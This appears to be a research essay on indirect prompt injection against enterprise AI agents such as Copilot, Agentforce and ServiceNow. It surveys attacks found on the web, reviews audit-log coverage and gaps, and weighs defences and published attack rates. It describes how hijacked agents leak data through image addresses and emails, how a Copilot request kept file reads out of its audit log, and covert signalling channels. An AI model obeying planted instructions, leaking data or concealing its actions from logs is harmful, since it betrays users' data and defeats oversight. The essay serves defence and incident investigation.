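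A few of the texts were meant to steal data, and the example Google published looked like a website owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or several hundred. Both surveys drew on the same archive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent searches would be.

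In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases and broke down the detections from its own monitoring by purpose. The largest group, 28.6%, were attempts to make an AI produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% were attempts to destroy data. The report gives the share of attempts to get past content checks as 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart. The 9.5% figure is probably right, because the chart's shares add up to almost 100% only with that figure.

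Unit 42 doesn't report the total number of detections or the share that sought data. One of its 12 cases sought data. In that case, a notice at the bottom of a personal website asked for a company's contact details. Unit 42 rated the notice "critical" because it grades texts by what they ask for, regardless of how likely they are to work.

Another case is better evidence of criminal interest. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The scammer had put real effort into these, including writing versions in several languages. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had fooled an ad checker in actual use, and the hidden text wasn't meant to obtain data. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against injection, says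 attackers are "actively" weaponising it. That is fair as a description of attempts, but its report doesn't show that they succeed.

Forcepoint, another security company, published the results of its own search for live injections in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes from the two reports that the web is "slowly but surely" filling with traps for AI agents. These traps are still rare, at one page in 124,000.

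We can learn little from these surveys about attacks on company agents, because those agents read emails, tickets and form submissions that no public archive contains. A thief who wanted Dana's price ceiling would write to her firm rather than post instructions on a website and hope her assistant found them. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both searched for particular phrases, so they would also have missed a careful attack such as Aim's EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI.

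### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used an AI agent's credentials to copy customer data from many companies. The agent was Drift, a chat program from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to their Salesforce records by giving it an OAuth token, which let it access those records without a password.

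The break-in began months earlier at Salesloft. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the thieves had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

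*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then used the tokens to query one company's Salesforce system after another between 8 and 18 August. They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk. One published query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Salesforce systems generally share these record types, so the thieves could reuse the same queries. One of their programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests they had automated the work.

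Larsen and colleagues at Google believe the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the records, the thieves searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a company that hosts databases. A customer who asks for technical help may paste such a credential into a support case, where it stays long after the problem is solved. A thief who finds it can use it to get into a system that was never connected to Drift.

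On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. At first, Salesloft believed only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. By 28 August, Google had found that the thieves had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

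In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. When Salesloft explained the break-in in September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025).

This was a confirmed theft of company data through an AI agent's access, but it didn't involve prompt injection. The thieves took the tokens and ran their own queries. They didn't need Drift's language model, so a model that ignored planted instructions wouldn't have stopped them. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the thefts didn't result from a weakness in Drift. The company had an interest in saying so, but Google's description of the queries also points to stolen credentials.

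The case shows how valuable an agent's credentials are. Zenity's planted email got only a few dozen customer records out of its test agent. With a token, the thieves could request thousands at a time because they didn't have to work through the agent. The tokens were also stored together, so one break-in at Salesloft gave access to the data of hundreds of its customers. Those customers could have limited the loss by giving Drift access to fewer records, which would also limit what an attacker could get by injection.

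### Why are confirmed thefts so scarce?

Criminals may have easier methods than prompt injection. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how the security firm Codewall got into the database behind Lilli, an assistant that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use. Codewall's own AI agent found an old kind of flaw. McKinsey's software handled the values in a request safely but inserted the field names directly into database commands. This gave Codewall access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files without logging in, whereas a prompt injection would have had to extract them through Lilli a few passages at a time.

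McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. Outside investigators found no evidence that Codewall or anyone else had accessed confidential client information. An independent analyst, Edward Kiledjian, thought Codewall had overstated what it demonstrated. But until the fix, an attacker could have used the same route without any employee asking Lilli a question.

AI tools also make ordinary break-ins easier. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the research group OALABS obtained the working files of a man with almost no hacking skill who had used the AI coding tools Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies. He gave them lists of addresses and vague instructions, and Claude found publicly documented flaws and wrote the code to exploit them. He got in without having to learn how any victim's agent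 worked, though there is no evidence that he made any money.

Google also attributes the low quality of the attacks it found to the effort they required and their limited payoff. Injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, now that agents can do more and criminals can automate their own work. This explanation has the most direct support, because criminals are known to have used the easier methods. But sending one email takes almost no effort, so the explanation doesn't fully account for why someone who wanted a particular company's secrets wouldn't at least try.

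Differences between companies' agents could deter some criminals. An attacker who writes to a furniture maker's agent doesn't know which tools it has, what its records look like or whether it can send email, and instructions that work there may fail at the next company. However, Zenity's agent listed its data sources and tools when asked by email, so an attacker may need only a few messages to learn this if the agent answers strangers. The explanation is even weaker for Microsoft 365 Copilot, because its customers use largely the same product and an attacker could have sent the same EchoLeak email to many of them.

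Published attacks are hard to reuse because vendors fix the flaws centrally and researchers usually wait for the fix before publishing. OpenAI, for example, stopped using the internal service that Check Point had exploited in ChatGPT. But Check Point warned that other companies' assistants might have the same weakness, according to TechRadar.

These repairs often take months, as they did for EchoLeak and ZombieAgent. An attacker who had found either flaw independently could have used it in the meantime. Some vendors don't make a repair. After AppOmni showed that one ServiceNow agent could recruit another through a planted ticket, ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed its customers. The company left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. If central repairs were the main thing stopping criminals, they should have been more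 likely to copy this attack, though it also requires tools that run without anyone's approval.

Thefts may also have happened unnoticed, since an attack like ShadowLeak sends nothing through the victim's own network. Kasabji adds that memory poisoning may leave no malicious program, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find. The Drift thieves were easier to trace because, although they deleted the jobs that had run their queries, Salesforce's logs survived and investigators could search them for the connection Drift used. Records of what an agent read can have gaps, which make such a search much harder.

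Vendors' assurances, such as Microsoft's about EchoLeak, don't settle whether criminals have stolen data unless the vendors publish what they checked. Poor detection means thefts could have gone unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that any did.

Finally, companies may know about thefts and not disclose them. In the Drift case, the 22 companies that had confirmed an impact were about 3% of the number Google thought might be affected. Some of the others may have lost nothing, and some may still have been investigating. But that case was well known, and Google and Salesforce were notifying the victims. If a single company lost data through its own agent, there might be no outsider to report it. The company might also announce the theft without explaining how it happened, especially if it had never established the cause.

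### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would be to search companies' incoming emails, tickets and form submissions for text written to make an agent send data out. If criminals prefer cheaper methods, the search should find very little. If it finds a lot, criminals are trying, and either the attempts are failing or the thefts are going unnoticed. Microsoft is well placed to run this search because it has already examined email traffic for promotional links. The search would have to judge what each message is meant to make an agent do, because looking for known phrases would miss messages like Aim's.

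Decoys could reveal thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed. Dana's firm could put a false password in a file that only its support agent's account can open, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the alarm went off while the agent's logs showed nothing unusual, the firm would know that its detection had failed. One alarm would prove little about other companies, but a few thousand decoys across many firms could show whether undetected theft is common. The decoys would not detect a thief who took only customer records and never tried the password.

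Researchers could test whether differences in set-up deter attackers by running imitation support agents with public inboxes and invented records. Some would use a vendor's standard template, and others would have unusual tools and record names. If attackers got data mainly from the standard agents, the differences would be protecting companies. If attackers ignored both groups even though the imitations looked worth attacking, that would support the explanation that they have easier methods.

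Vendors could use old records to check whether their fixes stopped thefts. If Microsoft still has records from before May 2025 of requests made by the Teams service that EchoLeak used, it could search them for long, unusual addresses on unfamiliar servers and publish its method. Thefts that stopped after the fix would show that central fixes matter. If there were no thefts even while the flaw was open, the fix couldn't explain why they are scarce.

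Non-disclosure is the hardest explanation to test from outside, but insurers, regulators and the firms that investigate break-ins learn of cases that never become public. They could publish annual totals by cause without naming the victims. A total for prompt injection would be reliable only if investigators could tell that planted text had caused the loss, which would require knowing what the agent had read.

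## Can an organisation find out what a hijacked agent read?

Suppose the sawmill's next offer to Dana's firm is exactly £420 per cubic metre, the ceiling in the confidential memo. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have planted an instruction in an email that made Dana's assistant reveal the figure. To find out which, Priya, the administrator, needs to know who was using the assistant, what it retrieved, which text carried the instruction, which tools ran, what data left and where it went. She may have to work quickly, because the law can set a deadline for reporting a breach.

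### What Microsoft records

Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for tracking and protecting a company's data, includes an audit log. Microsoft says the log records each use of Copilot and needs no further setup if auditing is turned on. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) adds that auditing is on by default for business customers, but only people with certain roles can search the log.

Each record shows who used Copilot, when, and in which program. It also lists the files, emails and other items Copilot accessed, with each item's name, location and sensitivity label, and shows whether Copilot read, created or changed it. The XPIADetected field shows whether Microsoft's software detected a planted instruction in an item. Priya can therefore search for every record that lists the memo.

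The record identifies the question and the answer by number, but the fields that Microsoft documents don't include their text. To read the text, Priya needs another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, which displays prompts and answers if she has the right permissions and policies. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that this tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. The user's mailbox holds another copy. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that one such copy contained a list of the files Copilot had consulted and the full answer in a common, easily reversed encoding.

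Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that without a retention policy these copies may disappear before legal or compliance staff can get to them. An older Microsoft guide lists two further gaps. The log doesn't identify the device, so Priya couldn't tell from it whether someone was using Dana's account on another computer. The log also doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. Microsoft may have closed these gaps since, as it has closed another that the guide lists.

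Copilot Studio agents can leave much less evidence. Knowles (2026) points out in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Purview records a conversation only if the user has signed in, so a stranger who chats with a company's public agent leaves no such record. The company can connect the agent to Application Insights, Microsoft's service for monitoring software, which captures the messages on both sides. But it doesn't show the agent's intermediate searches or the sources the agent found but discarded, according to Sayali-MSFT (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's help forum. In an earlier answer, Sayali-MSFT (2025) said that a separate table of transcripts covers web and test chats but not conversations in Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that it usually omits the sources' addresses.

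### What Salesforce records

Salesforce can keep a fuller record of what Agentforce does, but the customer has to turn much of it on. Salesforce's *Enable Trusted Agents with Data 360* describes an audit trail that stores the text of each prompt, details of the user and a toxicity score. It is unclear from this description whether the stored prompt includes everything the model received, including retrieved passages. If it does, an investigator could read the planted instruction alongside the records the attacker wanted. A log that complete would also be worth stealing, particularly because Salesforce (2025) has disabled masking of personal data for Agentforce.

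Two kinds of trace add detail. Session tracing records what the user typed, which part of the agent handled it and what the agent answered. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026), a May post on Salesforce's developer blog, introduced platform tracing, which records the work behind the answer, such as model calls and database queries. Both store their data in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, so the customer needs that product too. Platform tracing doesn't cover activity from before an administrator turned it on, so a firm that turns it on because it suspects a theft will have no platform trace of that theft.

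Agentforce's enhanced event logs record conversations, but administrators enable them separately for each agent and the logs last only seven days, according to a reply in *How to save a user's conversation log with an AgentForce employee agent?*, a thread on Salesforce's community site. In the newer tool for building agents, the logs are off unless the builder adds a line to the agent's script, according to a reply to a question from Argentieri.

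Seven days is short for an investigation. The Salesloft Drift thieves began copying Salesforce data on 8 August 2025, and Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. By then, a seven-day log would have lost the first five days of the theft. Companies can't fill such a gap with records from the model's supplier, because Salesforce protects privacy by requiring outside suppliers to keep none of its customers' data.

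| What Priya needs to know | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Studio agents | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The signed-in user | The signed-in user; anonymous chats leave no Purview record | User details in the audit trail |
| Text of question and answer | In the mailbox and in Purview's AI tools, not in the audit record | In Application Insights, if connected; Purview tries to retrieve it | In the audit trail and session traces, if on |
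| What the agent read | Names and locations of files, emails and other items | The same for signed-in users, but Application Insights omits discarded sources | Queries and other actions, if platform tracing is on |
| Which text carried the instruction | A flag on an item, if Microsoft's software detected the instruction | The same flag in Purview | Possibly in the stored prompt |
| Which tools ran | Plugins, including web search | Plugins in Purview; more with custom logging | Each action and its result, if platform tracing is on |
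| On by default | Yes | Yes in Purview, for signed-in users | No for platform tracing; off in newer agents for enhanced event logs |
| Extra product or charge | None for Microsoft's own AI products | None for Purview's records | Data 360; event logs use its credits |
| How long records last | Text depends on the company's retention policy | The same for text in Purview | Seven days for enhanced event logs |

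Microsoft charges by the record to log activity in other companies' AI products, and keeps those records for 180 days. A company that uses both Copilot and ChatGPT could therefore have a full log for Copilot and none for ChatGPT.

The table has no row for where the data went because none of these logs reliably records it. A log may record that an agent used its email tool, but when an answer contains an image, the browser fetches the image after the agent has finished, so the log may not include that request.

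### The Copilot audit gap

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a feature that relied on Microsoft's audit log. He noticed that when Copilot summarised a file, the log sometimes didn't record that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he could cause this by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file in its summary. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot.

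Korman writes that this let a user read a file "without leaving a trace", which may be a slight exaggeration. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes a record that lacked the file's name. If these accounts are right, an investigator could still see that someone had used Copilot and when, but not what Copilot had read. This could help an employee hide that they had copied a firm's designs before joining a competitor.

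Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although the report's status still showed that Microsoft was trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish a day later. His article appeared on 19 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then asked Copilot to find a recent document about the audit problem and summarise it without a link, and this time the log named the files. This is some evidence that the fix works, but the test covered only one way of asking.

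Microsoft didn't give the flaw a CVE number. It first told Korman that it issues numbers only when customers have to do something to protect themselves. He pointed out that its published policy was different. Microsoft then explained that it numbers flaws it repairs on its own servers only if it rates them "critical", and it had given this one the lower rating of "important". Korman accepts that this follows the policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

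On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. He objected that anyone using Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log, since he had triggered the flaw by accident. Hospitals may depend on such a log to show who opened patients' records. Pistachio sells software that watches for suspicious behaviour by employees, so it gains when companies worry about their logs. The details of Microsoft's replies also come from Korman alone. But his objection is sound, because customers needed to know not to rely on their old logs, even though they got the fix without installing anything.

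Microsoft could have acted a year earlier. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, spoke about Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reported his claim that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Schwartz doesn't describe the method, but Korman later added a note to his own article saying that Bargury had found and disclosed the same flaw. Anyone in the audience could have used the flaw during the following year.

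The gap also overlapped in time with EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed in May 2025. Aim's email told Copilot never to refer to the message, an instruction similar to Korman's request for a summary without a link. If the planted instruction affected the log as the typed one did, the attack could have kept its own email out of the record. Korman tested only typed requests, so this is a guess, but it weakens any assurance about EchoLeak that relies on customers' audit logs from that period.

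In late August 2025 Knowles, who works at the monitoring company Datadog, found another gap in Purview's log. Copilot Studio wasn't recording four kinds of change to an agent. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off Application Insights, published the new version and then questioned the agent anonymously from outside. The log would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

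Microsoft also rated this flaw "important" and had repaired the logging by October. In November Knowles found that two of the four changes, to sign-in and to Application Insights, had again stopped appearing reliably in the log. Microsoft's engineers told her in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the fault. *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, might help explain it. When the poster changed an agent's sign-in settings, the log recorded a change to the agent's icon instead. A firm that relies on an alarm for changes to sign-in settings should therefore change one on a test agent and check that the alarm goes off.

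### Looking for the price ceiling

In this invented example, Priya starts her investigation by searching for Copilot records that list the memo. She finds three from the past month. Two belong to the purchasing director, who wrote the memo. In the third, Copilot read the memo for Dana at 10:42 on a Monday. Dana is allowed to open the memo, so the record looks like ordinary work.

The record lists the memo under Dana's name and doesn't show whether her question or a planted instruction led Copilot to retrieve it. Priya finds the stored question, which was about delivery dates. The memo is a slightly odd result for that question, but Copilot searches by meaning, so a search about timber deliveries could return a memo about the timber contract.

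The same record lists a contract, two emails from the sawmill and an email from an address nobody at the firm knows. None of them is flagged as containing a planted instruction. This is only weak evidence that they are harmless, because an email worded well enough to get past Microsoft's classifier would probably not be flagged. In the ShareLeak test, Microsoft's software detected the attack, so an investigator could have used a flag like this to find the hostile text immediately.

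Priya opens the unknown sender's email and finds a paragraph in white letters. The log holds only the email's identifier, not its text, so if Dana had deleted the message and the firm had no other copy, Priya would know that Copilot had read something but not what. GeminiJack could use a shared document instead of an email. That would be worse evidence, because an attacker who owns the document could remove the instruction after the theft.

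The memo runs to two pages and names the sawmill's main rival. Microsoft's record lists the file but has no field for the passages that retrieval placed in the model's input. The attacker asked for "the buyer's limit", which suggests the £420 figure was the target, but Priya can't tell from the log whether the model received the paragraph containing it.

To learn whether any data left the firm, Priya needs the answer exactly as the model wrote it. If the copy in Dana's mailbox still includes the image's web address, Priya may be able to read the stolen figure in it. If the software removed the image before saving the answer, she has to check the browser's history or the logs of the firm's web gateway. A gateway that doesn't decrypt the traffic records only the name of the website.

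In an attack like EchoLeak, that website would belong to Microsoft, and only Microsoft's records could show where the figure went next. ShadowLeak left even less for the victim's employer to find, because it sent the data from OpenAI's servers. Priya could then show that someone had tried to steal the price ceiling and that Copilot had opened the memo, but not that the sawmill or anyone else had received the figure.

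The ServiceNow ticket attack would be easier to reconstruct in one respect, because the record agent copied the confidential text into Tom's ticket. Anyone who opened the ticket before he changed it could see what he had obtained. But the agent worked with Priya's rights, so the copying might look like her work, and she would have to explain that if she were investigating.

### Retrieved, cited and disclosed

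An assistant retrieves a file when its search places part of that file in the model's input. It cites a file when it names the file as a source in its answer. It discloses the file's contents when they reach someone who isn't entitled to them. Investigators who confuse these three events can greatly overestimate or underestimate the size of a breach.

Suppose Priya finds that the white paragraph was in the model's input for 12 of Dana's questions. Copilot's records for those questions list 150 different files and emails, and its answers cite 31 of them. The web gateway shows nine image requests with unusually long addresses, up to 2,000 characters each.

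The 150 items are Priya's best upper limit on what those runs could have exposed. That limit is too high if the model received only one paragraph of a long file. It may be too low because the model's input also included the chat history and perhaps notes from the assistant's memory, neither of which has to come from a listed file. For a Copilot Studio agent, a list taken from Application Insights would also omit any sources the agent found but discarded. For Copilot records from before the fix in August 2025, she could not assume the list was complete.

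The 31 citations don't reliably show what was stolen. Planted text can include an instruction not to name a source, as Aim's did, so the stolen file may not be cited. The list may also include many files whose contents only Dana saw. Citations are still useful for finding out what she was shown, and she may remember an answer that cited a document she didn't recognise.

The nine requests are the best evidence of disclosure, and together they could carry about 3,000 words. If the 150 items contain the names and addresses of 6,000 customers and each entry takes eight words, no more than 375 customers' details could have left this way. But Priya can't tell which customers were affected unless the gateway kept the full web addresses of the requests and she can decode them. Otherwise, the firm may have to warn all 6,000, even though it can show that the requests didn't carry the details of at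 least 5,625 of them.

Better records can also create work. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot consulted for a user as potentially relevant. Copilot may have opened some of those files only briefly while looking for an answer, and the employee may never have known they existed.

### Tracing a request from step to step

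Salesforce's platform tracing records how one step of an agent's work led to the next, which a list of files doesn't show. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about what software is doing. Each service involved in a request produces a record called a span, which contains the span's name, its duration, whether it succeeded and the identifier of the span that started it. An investigator can use those identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree.

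In Scott's example, a user's request triggered a call to the model, which started an action to look up an account. The action failed because its database query found no rows, and the agent called the model again and carried on. An ordinary error message would have shown only that an action had failed. For an attack like PipeLeak, a tree like this could show that a request to review one lead triggered a search of many others and then an email. The number of rows could also help limit the estimate of how much data was taken, although the spans in Scott's example don't list the rows themselves.

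The common format lets a company send its traces to another vendor's monitoring system, where it can keep them longer and someone who has taken over the agent can't easily delete them. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes such an export for session traces, each of which combines the messages, model calls and actions of a whole conversation. Each request can export only one conversation, which must have begun in the past 72 hours. A company therefore has to export its traces routinely, before it suspects a theft.

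Scott's examples all involve finding slow or broken steps, and a successful theft would contain neither. Each span has a status of "OK" or "ERROR". If a hijacked agent searches the leads and emails them to a stranger without an error, every span will be marked "OK", so an administrator who looks only for errors will miss the theft. The tree also covers only services that produce spans, so it may omit an image that loads in an employee's browser or an agent at another company.

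Even a complete tree shows only which operation started another, not which sentence led the model to act. The model may have received twenty passages before the agent sent an email, and the trace would connect the email to the whole input. To find the cause, Priya would need the full input so that she could rerun it with a different passage removed each time and see which removal stopped the email. Models don't always respond the same way to the same text, so she would have to repeat each test several times. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the attack.

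## Which defences limit the damage, and how well?

Logs help only after data may already have been stolen. To prevent a theft, a company or its vendor can try to stop the model from following planted text, limit what a hijacked agent can read, close the routes by which data leaves, or have a person approve the agent's actions. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Defences that rely on a model's judgement are probabilistic. Microsoft calls detecting planted instructions with certainty an open research problem, so it designs its products assuming that some will get through.

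### Marking, filtering and training

Microsoft developed a technique called spotlighting, which changes text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software can put a random marker before and after an incoming email, insert a special character between its words, or convert the whole email into a standard encoding that the model can read. The system prompt then includes an instruction not to obey anything marked in this way, but the model may still obey it.

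A classifier that detects prompt injection runs separately from the assistant's model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields was trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. When it flags text, the application has to block that text or take some other action. In the ShareLeak test, Microsoft's software flagged the attack, but the agent still sent the data.

Developers also train the assistant's own model on examples of planted text, so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. OpenAI uses an automated attacker that keeps producing new attacks during training.

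Many published defences look excellent because their developers tested them against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them against attackers who could adapt. The researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote programs that repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and revised the text. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

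Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. On a standard test, the success rate against spotlighting rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office rules, so a stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate mail.

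An attacker who emails Dana, the timber buyer, is in a weaker position than these researchers, who assumed almost unlimited computing power and whose program had access to each classifier's confidence. The attacker usually learns at most whether his email worked. However, he could buy the same assistant and practise on his own account. The competition's human participants also succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues evaluated, even with limited feedback. The researchers still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

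### Attack rates in 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, uses a test that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The test has 28 scenarios, including theft of private data, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger collection from the same source. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

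| Model | Anthropic's figure, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's figure, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Both companies were also reporting on their own products. However, Anthropic tested its models without added safeguards, which its rivals' public services may have included.

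A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same rates applied to office email, an attacker who sent one message to each of 1,000 employees could expect to hijack two assistants running on Opus 5, or 31 running on Sol. Even a low success rate per attempt may therefore be too high for a large company.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against an adaptive attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the scenarios. When Anthropic added "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to four. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

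In Anthropic's browser test, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone. None succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when probes and a second classifier, which checks the agent's outgoing actions, were on. With only 129 scenarios tested, the true share an attacker could beat might still be about 2%. The Decoder covered the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

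The safeguards made a larger difference to weaker models. In the same browser test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Safeguards haven't always helped this much. When Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer's screen, an attacker who made 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat.

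Attacks succeed more often in other tests. Wizwand's public ranking, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on LivePI, a collection of attacks from May 2026. The ranking doesn't contradict the system cards, because these models are older than Opus 5 and Astra and the attacks are different.

None of these tests covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce or ServiceNow's agents. A vendor may use one of the tested models but add its own retrieval, instructions and filters, and it can replace the model without the customer doing anything. A buyer therefore can't apply a system card's attack rate to the product.

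### Giving a hijacked agent less to find

A company can limit what an agent can access, whichever model it uses. If Dana's firm removes her access to the 198,000 files she doesn't need, a hijacked assistant can't read them, and neither can a thief who has her password. But someone has to decide who needs each file or site, which can take a large firm months.

Restricting the search is quicker than correcting the permissions. If an administrator excludes the personnel department's old site from Copilot, Copilot can't retrieve the salary spreadsheet there for Dana, though she can still open it herself. This gives administrators time to correct the permissions. But a thief with her password could still download the spreadsheet, and employees can't ask Copilot about anything useful on the excluded site. Neither measure protects the memo with the price ceiling, because Dana needs it for her work.

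Sensitivity labels can protect such a document. A label such as "Confidential" marks a file or email, and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule sets what software may do with items that carry it. A company can use such a rule to stop Copilot from summarising labelled files, even for employees who are allowed to open them. Dana could still read the memo, but her assistant couldn't use it.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents because of the label. The rule protected the contents, but the reply revealed that the email existed.

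The test followed a fault in the same protection. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite labels and DLP rules that should have prevented it. Customers first reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. By 20 February, the fix had reached most of the affected systems, according to TechInformed. Microsoft attributed the fault to "a code issue", but the public copies of its incident notice didn't include the number of customers affected or the date the fault began.

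Inboxes weren't affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages often contain the whole thread. If Dana had replied to the purchasing director's confidential email about the price ceiling, Copilot could have found his words in her reply.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft stressed nobody saw data they weren't authorised to see. The blog objects that this misses the purpose of the labels, and the objection is right for attacks that use planted text. An attacker who hijacks Dana's assistant uses her authority, so a rule that keeps labelled text from the assistant matters most when Dana is allowed to read that text. During the fault, a company that relied on the rule did not have that protection for those folders. None of these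 accounts reports that anyone used the fault to steal data.

Labels also protect only the files that have them, and few organisations in Varonis's sample had labelled their files. A company that labelled everything confidential would protect more but leave Copilot little data to use.

### Closing the exits

Exit controls are meant to stop data from leaving after an attacker has hijacked the agent and found something worth taking. Microsoft cites the example of its response to Johann Rehberger's report of a leak through images, when it blocked that route and restricted links to untrusted websites. Microsoft wrote that when a flaw is reported, it fixes the whole class of flaws, including variants, but in 2026 SearchLeak again got data out of Copilot through an image.

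A chat window that never loaded images from external sites would prevent attackers from using them to steal data. Users would lose some product photographs and logos, which seems a minor loss in an assistant that mostly answers in text. Vendors have instead tended to keep lists of permitted addresses. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak showed that such a list is only as safe as the sites on it, and Salesforce now leaves each customer's administrator to judge those sites.

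Agents that browse the web also need limits on which addresses they open. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests limiting a travel assistant to addresses that trusted sources return. This is stricter than OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, which ZombieAgent bypassed using complete addresses supplied by the attacker.

A company can let an agent email only approved recipients, which suits a finance agent that sends invoices to known customers but not a sales agent that answers new ones. The company can also limit the length of automatic replies. A limit of 150 words would probably have held Zenity's test agent to a few customer records per email instead of dozens, but a password or a price ceiling would still fit within the limit.

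Microsoft also warns of covert channels. If an attacker can tell whether an agent used a certain tool, planted text can make the agent use that tool to signal "yes" and skip it to signal "no", which reveals one bit each time. This is too slow for stealing a customer database, but about 20 such signals could convey a six-digit login code.

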